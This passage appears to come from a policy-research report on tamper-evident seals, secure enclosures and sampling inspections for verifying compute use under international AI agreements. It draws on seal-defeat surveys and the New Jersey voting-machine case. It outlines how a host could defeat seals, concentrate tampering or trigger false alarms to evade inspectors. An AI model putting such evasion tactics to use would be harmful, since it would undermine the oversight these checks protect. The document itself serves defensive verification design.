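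In the same talk, Johnston is more favourable to one kind of machine, the blink comparator, which switches rapidly between "before" and "after" pictures so that any difference stands out. He considers it a powerful way to check adhesive label seals. Without some such comparison, he regards those labels as useful only in a few situations. His joking examples are when the adversary is under eight years old and treaty monitoring, where "inspecting" the seal gives observers an excuse to get inside the facility. The second example also makes a serious point, since inspectors who come to check a seal can look at other things too.

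The reader for the IAEA's Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) compares photographs, so both of Johnston's remarks apply. The comparison should help inspectors, provided they also look at the seal themselves.

### Countermeasures

About 60% of the 393 attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, according to Johnston, and another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. That leaves 13%, or about 50 attacks, without a feasible countermeasure.

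Some countermeasures involve small changes to the seal, but more often people have to install or inspect it differently. Most inspectors, for example, don't have an unused seal to compare with the one they are checking. Many companies dispose of old seals carelessly, which supplies counterfeiters with parts. Johnston mainly recommends hands-on training, in which inspectors learn the likely attacks on the seal they use and practise on samples that have already been attacked.

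These percentages describe what the team thought would work, not how many attacks the countermeasures stopped in practice. Johnston and Garcia describe a common pattern in which a worried manager asks whether there is a simple remedy, hears that there is, relaxes and never introduces it. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) likewise reports that users almost never made the changes. A countermeasure can also introduce new vulnerabilities, so the seal should be assessed again afterwards, but this too was rare.

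### Voting machines in New Jersey

*Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) describes a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines that produced an unusually detailed record of seals in everyday use. Most of the state's counties had computerised machines that kept no paper record of individual votes. The counting software was in replaceable memory chips, and someone who swapped a chip could falsify one election after another. Appel, a Princeton computer scientist and expert witness for the plaintiffs, found that he could swap a chip in under seven minutes if there were no seals. The state intended to rely on seals as its main protection.

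Until 2008, the counties whose machines Appel examined put no seal on the cover over the chips. When he pointed this out, the state added several for that November's election. He had no experience with such seals but defeated them, so in December the state proposed a different set. Appel spent about two days designing and making tools in his basement workshop. He then removed and replaced every seal in court in less than 45 minutes, including the seven minutes he spent on the chips. The judge wrote that most of the seals looked unaltered to her untrained eye and that a few had minimal damage.

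In March 2009 the state came up with a fourth arrangement, with six kinds of seal in nine places. Johnston, who was testifying unpaid and in a private capacity according to Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say*, demonstrated how to defeat these too. He told the court that he had never seen so many seals on one system, and that even high-security uses such as nuclear safeguards had at most three. He thought adding seals reduced security because inspectors had less attention for each one and needed more training. One new type of label was so delicate that the state's elections director ruined nine in a row before applying one successfully, and the gaps in its adhesive could have been mistaken for signs of tampering.

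Poor checking was as much of a problem as the seals themselves. Poll workers had to write down the number of one seal when voting ended, but only half of a sample of 50 forms from the February 2008 primary contained a seal number. That November, Appel and other observers watched workers close five polling stations. About half of the teams didn't know what to do with the seals, and two teams left them on the floor. The workers' instruction manuals didn't explain what the seals were for. The workers also had no list of the correct numbers, so they probably wouldn't have noticed a counterfeit seal with the wrong number.

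In February 2010 the judge ordered New Jersey to write a protocol for using seals on its voting machines, with a training curriculum and proper records of serial numbers. The state missed the July deadline and by late September had still not chosen the seals. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, as of 2011* counts four seal arrangements followed by three purported seal use protocols.

Appel doubts that even the best protocol could have protected the voting machines. He thinks seals can work if the container is designed for sealing, the seals only have to hold for a limited time, attackers have limited access, and the institution has good reasons to report anything odd. The machines met none of these conditions. They stood in warehouses for months and in school gyms for days, and staff had to open them every year or two to change the batteries. Other researchers also found ways to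 make the machines miscount votes without touching a sealed part.

An AI server is more like such a voting machine than a drum of plutonium, because technicians have legitimate reasons to open it. An international inspector would have one advantage over New Jersey's poll workers, because the inspector's employer would want to know about tampering. The New Jersey officials responsible for the seals would have had to report problems with their own elections.

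Appel also points out that an attacker who wants only to cast doubt on an election can simply cut the seals. A disgruntled technician could cast similar doubt on a data centre the same way.

### Does a fast defeat make a seal useless?

When Johnston's team showed security managers its attacks, some wondered whether seals were worth using. Johnston replied that seals can be quite effective if people use them correctly, and that nobody considers locks or safes pointless, though everyone knows a burglar can open them. The attacks would make seals pointless only if several other things were also true.

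One assumption is that the seals in the survey resemble the seals in question. The team worked for sponsors, including the IAEA, and did not choose the seals at random. It studied 244 designs in detail when more than 5,000 were on sale. The median of 43 seconds is therefore weak evidence about the market as a whole. But over half of the 244 were in critical uses, and 46 of them, about 19%, had a role in nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. Every seal in the survey, including those 46, was defeated within about 30 minutes.

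Johnston's summaries don't name the 46 or give separate times for them. "Somewhere in the world" covers national programmes as well as the IAEA's, and some of those were old-fashioned. Russia's, for example, was still using wax seals. So we can't tell from the survey how long the IAEA's cap seal lasted, or even whether the team tested it. Johnston is a little more specific about COBRA, the seal that inspectors check by photographing a pattern of cut fibres. He groups it with other seals that rely on complex patterns, which in his team's experience are often easier to counterfeit or move than people assume. He also found the devices that read these seals relatively easy to fool.

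The managers' conclusion also assumes that attacks that work in a laboratory would work in the field. The survey may overstate how easily seals can be defeated, because most of its attacks were never tested against an inspector and because seals are rarely the only protection. The IAEA often pairs COBRA with a cap seal, and links some of its electronic seals to cameras. An attacker has to get past all the protections used together, and Johnston and Garcia admit that such combinations are extremely difficult to analyse. The survey may also understate how easily seals can be defeated, because the team had limited time and money and often very few samples. On some jobs it received a single seal, which it had to return undamaged. A government could spend far more and study the seals in its own buildings for months.

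An attack on a seal succeeds only if inspectors miss the tampering. The few tests with real inspectors probably overstated their skill, because managers tended to send their best people, who knew they were being tested and were on high alert. At a conference in 2006, about 70 experts on tamper detection tried to pick out the food and medicine packages that a student had opened and closed again using simple methods. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, report that the experts' answers were statistically no better than guessing. In another of the team's experiments, volunteers judged whether impressions of ancient-style clay seals were genuine. They were wrong nearly a third of the time and called too many of the impressions fake.

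Neither experiment involved safeguards inspectors or their seals. The volunteers weren't taught to spot a counterfeit, although measuring the impressions would have helped because the fakes were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller on average. That supports Johnston's argument for training inspectors and giving them a genuine seal to compare. But his claim that seals work if people use them correctly depends on how much training improves detection, which the experiments didn't measure.

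For a sealed server, the share of type 4 defeats may also be a more relevant measure than the median attack time. Time matters to a thief at a lorry stop, who might have two minutes but not 30. A host that has the server in its own building for a year has enough time for either, so the important question is whether the attack leaves traces that inspectors could find. If about one attack in seven leaves nothing that any known method would detect, better inspection could help only with the other six.

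Attack time affects how many seals a host could defeat. At 43 seconds each, one practised person could defeat 1,000 seals in about 12 hours, not counting any time spent inside the servers.

Finally, the data are old. The 244-seal survey dates from 2006, and Johnston and Warner presented the same figures in 2010. The survey predates the IAEA's FVPS, introduced in 2022, and its newest electronic seal, the AUAS. *Roger G. Johnston Papers & Talks* lists appearances up to 2020 but no newer survey of seals. The FVPS does address one of Johnston's complaints, since inspectors compare each seal with reference photographs. That is a reason to expect it to do better than many seals of 2006, but the old figures can't show how much better. To find out, an independent team would have to attack the FVPS and publish at least a summary of the results.

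So the managers were wrong to conclude that seals are useless, but the surveys show that a seal being expensive, electronic or in nuclear use is not reason enough to rely on it. Johnston thinks a modest seal used carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. The New Jersey case shows how badly seals can be used. There is much less published evidence about how well careful use works against a skilled attacker.

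### Anti-evidence seals

Johnston proposes a different kind of seal because he thinks most seals detect an opening well enough but do a poor job of protecting the evidence until an inspector arrives.

An "anti-evidence" seal reverses this. It stores a secret when it is installed and erases the secret immediately if it detects an opening, so the secret's presence indicates that nobody has opened the seal. The intruder then has no evidence to hide, and copying the hardware doesn't help because the copy would need the secret. The meshes around cryptographic modules erase keys for a similar reason, but Johnston's team built its seals from a few dollars' worth of parts.

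The Time Trap, for example, sits inside the container and generates a random number, the key, which the installer writes down. When a light sensor detects that someone has opened the container, the seal calculates a short code from the key and the current time. It displays the time and the code permanently and erases the key.

Johnston gives a simplified version of the calculation. Suppose the key is 97,216 and someone opens the container at 10:30, which the seal treats as the number 1,030. Dividing the key by the time gives 94.38. The seal drops the fraction and keeps subtracting 26 until the result is no larger than 26, which leaves 16. The 16th letter of the alphabet is P, so the display shows 10:30 and P.

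An inspector who knows the key and opens the container at 10:30 can do the same calculation and expect the letter P. If an intruder opened the container the night before, the display is stuck at the time of the break-in. The intruder could leave a fake that shows the right time when the inspector arrives, but it would also have to show the right letter, which the intruder can't calculate because the seal has already erased the key.

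The prototype displays two letters, each from a set of 13, because a single letter from a set of 26 would be too easy to guess. Two letters give 169 possible codes and a 0.6% chance of guessing correctly. The intruder has seen one code, but about 400 of the 65,535 possible keys would have produced it, so seeing it helps little in predicting the next one. A longer code would lower that chance further.

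Other designs release the secret only to someone with a password. The Talking Truck Cargo Seal stores one of 135 slogans of an imaginary haulage company, and the inspector's reader speaks it aloud. Silence or the wrong slogan means someone has been inside. Johnston prefers a voice to an automatic verdict because he thinks it keeps the inspector involved.

These seals can also show whether an inspector did the job. Inspectors check a seal by reading a secret that headquarters hasn't told them, and they have to report it back, so they can't fill in the form from an office. Johnston calls this "anti-gundecking", after an old naval term for shirking. The same idea works for continuous monitoring. The device regularly sends a secret "all OK" value instead of an alarm, so a host can't block the signal without being detected.

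Most of the evidence for this comes from the inventors. Los Alamos rated the security of conventional seals as low and its four prototypes as medium to high, but reported no attempt by an outside team to defeat the prototypes. Johnston and Garcia themselves warn that people who assess their own products tend to find few vulnerabilities.

Anti-evidence also depends on the sensor detecting intruders and the secret staying hidden. If an intruder gets in without triggering the sensor, the secret remains intact and the seal will indicate that the container is unopened. Johnston criticises encrypted seals because an attacker with physical access might read out the key. The Time Trap also keeps its key in a small processor, so its security depends on detecting the intruder before they reach it. Johnston and Warner also list problems with battery life, reliability and false alarms, and note that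 the approach requires more work than most users currently do.

The first item on their list is that nobody was interested in better seals. By 2006 the team had designed more than 20 anti-evidence seals but lacked the money to take more than four beyond proof of principle. Such a seal would also have a practical drawback in an AI server, because each authorised repair would erase the secret. Someone other than the host would have to set a new one, since anyone who knows the secret can program a counterfeit.

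## Where seals and enclosures could go on AI hardware

An inspector might hope to rely on an accelerator's own security features instead of seals. The main one is confidential computing, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as a set of technologies for protecting data in storage, in transit and in use. The processor encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. An inspector who trusted that signature could check a server without visiting it.

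The signature depends on a secret key stored inside hardware that the host owns. Confidential computing mainly protects against hostile software and assumes that the owner does not tamper with the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that Nvidia does not claim its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have since shown that someone with physical access to a server's motherboard can undermine confidential computing without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven (2025). Under an international agreement, the inspected party has that access.

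Chips with better built-in security would help. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators announced in January 2026, encrypts all the links between its processors, VentureBeat reports. That makes probing the wires inside a rack less useful, but the encryption still relies on keys that the owner can attack. Manufacturers also usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An enclosure could instead go around accelerators that the host already has.

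### Evidence of tampering or a response to it

The most detailed proposal for physical protection is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting each accelerator in its own enclosure with its memory and a small secure processor. All data and instructions would pass through the secure processor, which could enforce agreed rules, such as a cap on the total computation in one training run. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secrets on both chips and permanently disable the accelerator, perhaps by blowing many microscopic fuses.

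Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report is less strict about the enclosure. If an agreement only requires inspectors to find out what the accelerators have done, evidence of tampering is enough, according to the report, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. To guarantee how the accelerators will be used in future, the enclosure also has to disable them before anyone can get round the rules. Otherwise, a host that openly leaves the agreement, and so no longer needs to hide broken seals, could cut them all on the same day and keep using the accelerators.

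Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Large capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and designers could add them to existing accelerators. Thousands of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage permanently closes, could be spread through the chip, but only if the manufacturer designs them in. The most experimental idea is to put nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, on the chip's surface.

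All of these make a false alarm expensive. At $30,000 per accelerator, an enclosure that wrongly destroyed a rack of 72 would cost the host more than $2 million. A host would therefore want a much lower false-alarm rate than the published radio-sensing experiments have achieved.

A tamper response may not stop a state. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public break of any of them. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because a violation on the scale that Baker and colleagues consider would use thousands of accelerators for months.

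### Choosing the boundary

The protected boundary can enclose anything from one chip to a whole data centre. The inspector's instruments also need a protected boundary.

| Boundary | What it shows if intact | What has to pass through it | Repairs that open it | Closest existing device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Nobody has reached the chip's circuits | Power, data, heat | None, since technicians replace the whole part | PUF coating |
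| Accelerator board | Nobody has probed or replaced a part on the board | Power, fast data links, heat | Any repair to the board | Mesh or PUF cover |
| Server | Nobody has opened the chassis | Power, data cables, air or coolant | Failed boards, memory and internal cables | Loop seal or particle tag on the lid, radio sensing |
| Rack | Nobody has opened the doors or removed a server | Bulk power, coolant, network cables | Any repair to a server or switch | Active loop seal that logs each opening |
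| Group of racks | Nobody has entered the space or moved hardware | Power, coolant, people, external network | Any repair inside | Door seals and cameras |
| Inspector's device | Nobody has opened the instrument | A little power, one or two data cables | Only repairs to the instrument | IAEA camera housing |

The choice also affects how much data the accelerators have to encrypt, because the host can read or alter anything that crosses the boundary unencrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 using its ordinary circuits would need about 11% of its computing power to encrypt all traffic to and from its fast memory. Encrypting the direct links to other accelerators would take about 3%, and the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could reduce this overhead. But the estimate favours a boundary large enough to contain all the accelerators that exchange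 data over the fast links, since only the slower traffic would have to cross it.

### Chips and boards

A boundary around the chip package is the smallest and probably the hardest to get through. The manufacturer could add it at the factory, before anyone could tamper with the package in transit. An attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rebuilds circuits at microscopic scale. The boundary would not interfere with repairs, because nobody opens a chip package to repair it.

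Heat makes it difficult to put a protective layer over the chip. Nvidia's B200, an accelerator one generation newer than the H100, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which a metal plate pressed against the chip carries away. Any layer between the chip and the plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" inside each accelerator instead of using an outer layer. Each block checks for a valid licence, and includes a fresh random number in the check so that the host can't reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable a great many blocks rather than get through a single enclosure. The design works only for new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding such changes to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new accelerators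 would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

An enclosure around the accelerator board could protect existing hardware sooner. The nearest precedent is the mesh and PUF covers that protect cryptographic modules, though these have never been used on hardware that produces so much heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to remove the heat. In an air-cooled machine, air could pass through metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool, while a radio sensor checks that the foam has kept its shape. In a liquid-cooled machine, the coolant pipes could run through the enclosure wall, or a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall. The heat exchanger leaves no opening for a probe, but it requires a pump inside the enclosure, which nobody could repair without opening the enclosure.

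TamperSec, a start-up, is trying to build enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advert on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claimed that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The job includes designing sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests some kind of mesh. In a comment, jonathan h argued that focused ion beams can edit features as small as about 7 nanometres, fine enough to alter an H100.

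The company was hiring people to design and prototype the hardware, so the claim probably describes what it hopes to achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) still listed TamperSec's enclosure among proposed solutions. There are no published test results for it, so nobody can compare it with IBM's certified modules.

### Servers

The server is the smallest boundary that an inspector could protect with ordinary safeguards seals. A loop seal could join the lid to the chassis, or a reflective particle tag could cover the seam between them. If the seal is intact and the chassis is undamaged, the inspector can infer that nobody has lifted the lid, but somebody could still have reached inside through the vents, cable sockets or drive bays. Each tray in one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks has eight slots for drives, and removing a drive leaves a hole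 large enough for a tool.

Designers could reduce the number of authorised openings by keeping the parts that fail most often outside the sealed space. Many servers already let technicians replace drives, fans and power supplies without removing the lid. An inner wall that lets air through would have to separate those parts from the sealed space. Replacing an accelerator or a memory module would still mean opening the sealed space.

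Baker and colleagues consider a much more ambitious server enclosure, which would be "compliance-locked" as well as tamper-resistant. Unlike a server with only a lid seal, this one would stop working if it detected a prohibited workload, even in a data centre the inspectors didn't know about. But they list the design and manufacture of such enclosures among the unsolved research problems. They also warn that one party could abuse a mechanism that can shut down another's computers, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

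Funding for this work has been small compared with the price of the hardware. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024. Longview Philanthropy then offered $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware mechanisms in general, including prototypes and secure enclosures. At most, $10 million would buy about 330 H100s.

### A liquid-cooled rack of 72 accelerators

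Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, holds 18 computing trays with four accelerators each, and nine trays of switches that connect the accelerators. At 1,200 watts each, the accelerators give off 86 kilowatts of heat, and the whole rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts.

Water carries away most of this heat. Removing 86 kilowatts takes about two litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C on its way through. At a typical speed of 1.5 metres per second, that flow needs an inlet and an outlet pipe, each about 4 cm wide. Someone could drain either pipe and pass a tool through it, so the inspector would have to include the pipe joints in the seal or fit a heat exchanger at the boundary. Some of the remaining heat leaves as warm air, so a sealed rack would also need vents.

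The cables are a stronger reason to seal the rack as a unit. About 5,000 copper cables run between the computing trays and the switches, and all of them stay inside the boundary if it surrounds the whole rack. If each tray had its own boundary, nearly 300 cables would have to leave every computing tray, though through a few dense connectors. The links to the rest of the data centre are much easier to manage. With one network link per accelerator, 72 data cables would cross the rack's boundary, plus a smaller number for storage and management.

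Repairs are a reason to seal each tray separately rather than the whole rack. Two door seals could cover the entire rack, provided nobody can remove the side panels. But to replace a failed accelerator, a technician opens a door, unplugs the tray's network cables at the front and slides the tray out, which disconnects its power, coolant and copper cables at the back. Opening the door breaks its seal, and the inspector loses the evidence for all 72 accelerators.

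If each of the 27 trays had its own seal, the same repair would open only one seal and affect four accelerators. The other 26 seals would stay intact. But pulling out a tray exposes the lid of the tray underneath, so the lids would need their own seals or tags in addition to the seals that fasten the trays to the frame.

A reasonable arrangement would combine the two levels. An inspector could put a passive seal or particle tag on every tray lid and an active fibre seal on each door when the rack is installed. The door seals would log every opening, and the host would have to match each opening to a repair. At the next visit, the inspector could compare the log with the repair records and check the tray lids, starting with those next to repaired trays. The seals inside the rack would also have to tolerate its warm air, which the Puck could not do.

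The host could also avoid most repairs by sealing in more accelerators than it needs and leaving failed ones in place, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. They think this would be easier in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others. Larger enclosures need more spares. If each accelerator had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a rack of 72 would have about an even chance of losing at least one.

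Keeping one four-accelerator tray as a spare would idle 5.6% of the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the acceptable extra cost of the whole FlexHEG system is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level political support. One spare tray would therefore slightly exceed the budget for a regulated host, even before the cost of an enclosure. The spare also wouldn't help if a switch or coolant pump failed, so the rack would still need some repairs.

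### Pods, containers and whole buildings

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, emphasize larger boundaries more. One is the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together on the same task. A pod can be a single rack of 72 accelerators, for example, or several racks. Inspectors would check the hardware inside and then monitor its physical integrity, while a gateway computer handled all traffic in and out. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of at least a few feet around each pod, partly to make it harder for nearby equipment to pick up signals from it.

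If an accelerator in the pod fails, the host could prove that it is switched off and leave it in place. To replace it, the host would have to wait for an inspector to watch the work. Harack and colleagues don't know how much this would reduce efficiency and call for research on it. Active seals that operators can open themselves would avoid the wait, but no independent observer would see the work.

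Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a shipping container for military users who want to hide where their computers are. Both sides would check the hardware in a jointly controlled facility and close the container, and the host could then take it anywhere. Equipment inside would keep sending the inspectors evidence that nobody had opened the container. If the container lost contact for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring it back for another inspection.

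A sealed container of AI hardware is the closest AI equivalent of a sealed cask of spent fuel, but its tamper sensors could reveal its location. An inspecting state could cause a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and note when the sensors registered it. Repeating this from a few places would reveal the container's position. Less sensitive sensors would make that harder but would also be worse at detecting tampering. Harack and colleagues themselves call the container idea highly speculative. Repairs would also be slow because the host would have to return the container to the joint facility. Otherwise, it would have to tolerate the failed parts.

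The largest boundary is the data centre. Inspectors could check that the building matches its design and that it contains the declared hardware in the declared arrangement. Baker and colleagues point to a similar IAEA practice, in which inspectors visit a nuclear plant during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. After these checks, inspectors would watch the doors and other transit points, using cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors. Technicians could repair servers without opening the boundary, but inspectors would have to track every part that came in or went out.

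Harack and colleagues expect most tamper-evident mechanisms to have no effect on the host's security. That seems right for a passive seal on a lid, but less convincing for cameras and microphones, since the host has to make sure they don't record secrets.

### How much a guarded building helps

An attacker who can take a server away can work on it in a laboratory for months, ruin several others for practice, and use any machine they need. Only a very strong enclosure offers much protection then, preferably one that destroys the keys or the accelerator when someone breaks in. If the server must stay in a building where inspectors monitor the doors, the attacker has to bring tools in or get the accelerators out without anyone noticing. The enclosure can then be weaker, because it only has to make the work slow or conspicuous.

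Petrie and Aarne use this reasoning to argue for nuclear seals. They think seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt, and note that data centres usually have cameras already. They accept that attackers can apparently defeat some older seals, but doubt that anyone could defeat them on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators undetected.

Johnston's surveys suggest, however, that the seals alone won't delay an attacker for long. Most of the delay would have to come from the work inside the servers and the risk of being caught on camera. The attacker may be the host, whose own guards would then offer no protection, so the cameras have to belong to the inspectors or at least be outside the host's control.

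The argument also depends on how many machines the attacker has to open. A secret training run might need thousands of altered accelerators, and the host would have to hide thousands of openings. But Harack and colleagues point out that in some systems a single modified device inside a pod could expose large amounts of sensitive data. An inspector who finds 999 of 1,000 seals intact there has not ruled out a violation. Strong enclosures make more sense for the few devices that hold important keys, with cheaper seals on the rest.

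### Sealing the inspector's own equipment

Inspectors could also leave the accelerators unsealed and seal the instruments that monitor them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between servers, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as a rack's power consumption. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the host says it has computed. Each instrument would have a tamper-evident enclosure, and inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of them.

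Enclosing a tap or power meter is much closer to what the IAEA already does with its cameras. The device is small, gives off little heat and needs only a few cables, so it can go in an anodised aluminium box without large vents. The inspectors own it, so they can choose the case and the seal, and the host's technicians never have a reason to open it. If it fails, an inspector can replace the whole unit and take the old one for examination. Inspectors could also protect its readings with the same kind of authentication codes that Sandia developed for its radio seals.

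The number of devices depends on how precise the inspectors want to be. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error might require one sensor or tap for every accelerator, or millions in total. Using one per rack would cut the number by a factor of 72 for the NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, but a host could then hide more computation within the margin of error. Taps that capture all the traffic between accelerators would be difficult to fit, because manufacturers build some of those connections into the accelerator's package.

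The host also has reason to distrust these boxes, which might contain equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use simple, open designs and that the host be allowed to scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The host has to do this before installation, because opening an installed device to check it would also give the host a chance to alter it. The inspectors could deliver more devices than they need. The host would choose some at random to dismantle, and the inspectors would seal and install the rest while the host watched.

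A seal on a monitoring device's enclosure doesn't protect the device's connection to what it measures. The host could leave a network tap untouched and run another cable around it, or power some of the accelerators from a conductor that the power meter doesn't cover. Someone might also be able to turn a camera to face the wall. The inspector would have to seal the plugs at both ends, record the cable routes and check for new cables. The IAEA's rule of examining the whole sealing system would apply here too.

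Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It computes hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of all the traffic in and out, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The host keeps the original data. If the inspectors later ask about some of the traffic, the host has to send data that match the hashes to a separate, secure facility for checking.

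The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can see what the other's equipment sends but can't interfere with it. If the host's component altered a hash, the inspectors' component could detect it. This reduces the need for seals on the processors, but the splitters and the fibres between them would still need protection. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that no other communication route leaves the building and leave the physical monitoring to others, so their device could only complement seals and cameras.

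It is also untested. The software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that does part of the job at that speed, and Cankaya's group expects a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. A trial could include the seals and the box at little extra cost.

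Inspectors may need some accelerators of their own. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" on which inspectors could rerun random parts of the host's work and check whether the results match. The inspectors would supply and physically secure the computers, while the host would control the surrounding room and check everything that left it, to protect its secrets. These machines would produce as much heat per accelerator as the host's and break down in the same ways, but the inspectors could do the repairs themselves, so repairs would not give the host a chance to tamper with them.

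## Inspecting thousands of seals

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 servers if each server holds eight. An inspector who spent 20 minutes on each server would need more than two working years. Inspectors can instead check a random sample. Baker suggests that they request specific chips by their unique identifiers, and that they arrive at random times and at short notice so that the host can't prepare.

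### Missed tampering and false alarms

An inspector can miss tampering by accepting a seal that someone has opened and reclosed, or raise a false alarm by reporting tampering with a seal that nobody has opened.

Suppose a seal reader scores how well two photographs of a seal match, and the inspector rejects any seal that scores below a threshold. Dust, wear and poor lighting lower the scores of untouched seals, so a strict threshold will reject some of them, while a lenient one will accept some skilfully repaired seals. Johnston and Garcia explain that a low rate of one error usually means a high rate of the other. A better seal or reader can reduce both rates at once, which moving the threshold can't do.

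For most uses, they consider the two errors about equally bad, because a false accusation can have serious repercussions. They make exceptions for cheap, disposable items and for cases a laboratory can reliably settle. A server is too expensive to throw away, so inspectors would want a reliable second check before accusing a government of cheating.

A host can also cause false alarms on purpose. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop coming. A host could knock or overheat intact seals until the inspectors loosened the threshold.

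### How many servers to check

Suppose the host has altered a share *p* of the servers, and an inspector who examines an altered server recognises the tampering with probability *d*. To detect anything, the inspector has to pick an altered server and then recognise the tampering, so each check succeeds with probability *pd* and fails with probability 1 − *pd*. The chance that *n* checks all fail is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

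1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this formula without *d* because it assumes that every check finds any flaw present. That assumption is optimistic for seals, given that Johnston's team defeated every kind it studied.

If the host has altered 1% of the servers, reaching 95% confidence takes 299 inspections when *d* is 1 and 598 when *d* is 0.5. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 divided by *pd*.

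With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per server, inspecting all 12,500 servers would produce 12 or 13 false alarms on average. Inspectors who instead sampled 598 servers per visit would get at least one false alarm on about 45% of visits.

The choice of threshold also affects how many inspections the formula requires. For example, a strict threshold might have a *d* of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a lenient one 0.5 and 0.1%. The strict threshold requires only 332 inspections but produces about three false alarms in a data centre whose operator is honest, while the lenient one requires 598 and produces fewer than one on average. If each alarm takes a week to resolve, the lenient threshold is probably better despite the extra inspections.

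#### What the formula assumes

The inspectors have to choose servers at random from a complete list, because a server missing from the list can't be selected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. The host also must not be able to repair or swap a server after learning that the inspectors have chosen it.

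A less obvious assumption is that each inspection of an altered server has an independent chance of success. A *d* of 0.5 could mean that inspectors notice half of all altered seals more or less at random, in which case 598 inspections are enough. But it could also mean that there is a 50% chance that the host has found an attack that inspectors never notice. Then even inspecting every server gives only a 50% chance of detection. A government that had rehearsed one good attack would probably use it on every server, so the second case seems at least as likely as the first.

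The right value of *p* depends on how many accelerators the host would need for a violation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s. If the host had to alter that many accelerators in a cluster of 100,000, *p* would be 20%, and 29 inspections would be enough even with a *d* of 0.5. If the 20,000 were spread across four million accelerators, *p* would be 0.5%, and about 1,200 inspections would be needed at the same *d*.

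#### Small populations and single servers

The formula treats every draw as if the inspectors might pick the same server twice. In practice they would cross each server off the list, which makes later draws slightly more likely to hit an altered one. With *N* servers, *K* of them altered, and *d* equal to 1, the chance of missing all of them is

(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …

with one factor for each inspection. For 12,500 servers, this correction reduces the sample only from 299 to 295.

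It matters more for racks of 72 accelerators, because 100,000 accelerators fill only 1,389 racks. If the host has altered 1% of them, or 14 racks, the inspectors need to check 267. Checking a rack also takes more work than checking a server. If each rack has one seal on each of its 27 trays and two on its doors, 267 racks have about 7,700 seals.

The host can choose how to spread its changes across racks. If it altered one accelerator in each of 1,000 racks, 72% of all racks would contain an altered accelerator, and with a *d* of 0.5 the inspectors would need to check only seven racks. Concentrating the changes in 14 racks is much safer for the host, so inspectors should plan for that case.

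Sampling works badly if a single altered server matters, for example because it could leak valuable data. The chance of finding it is *d* × *n*/*N*. Inspectors who sampled 299 would find it only 2.4% of the time, even if they never missed tampering.

| Units in the cluster | Altered | Inspections for 95% if *d* = 1 | Inspections for 95% if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 servers | 125 | 295 | 591 |
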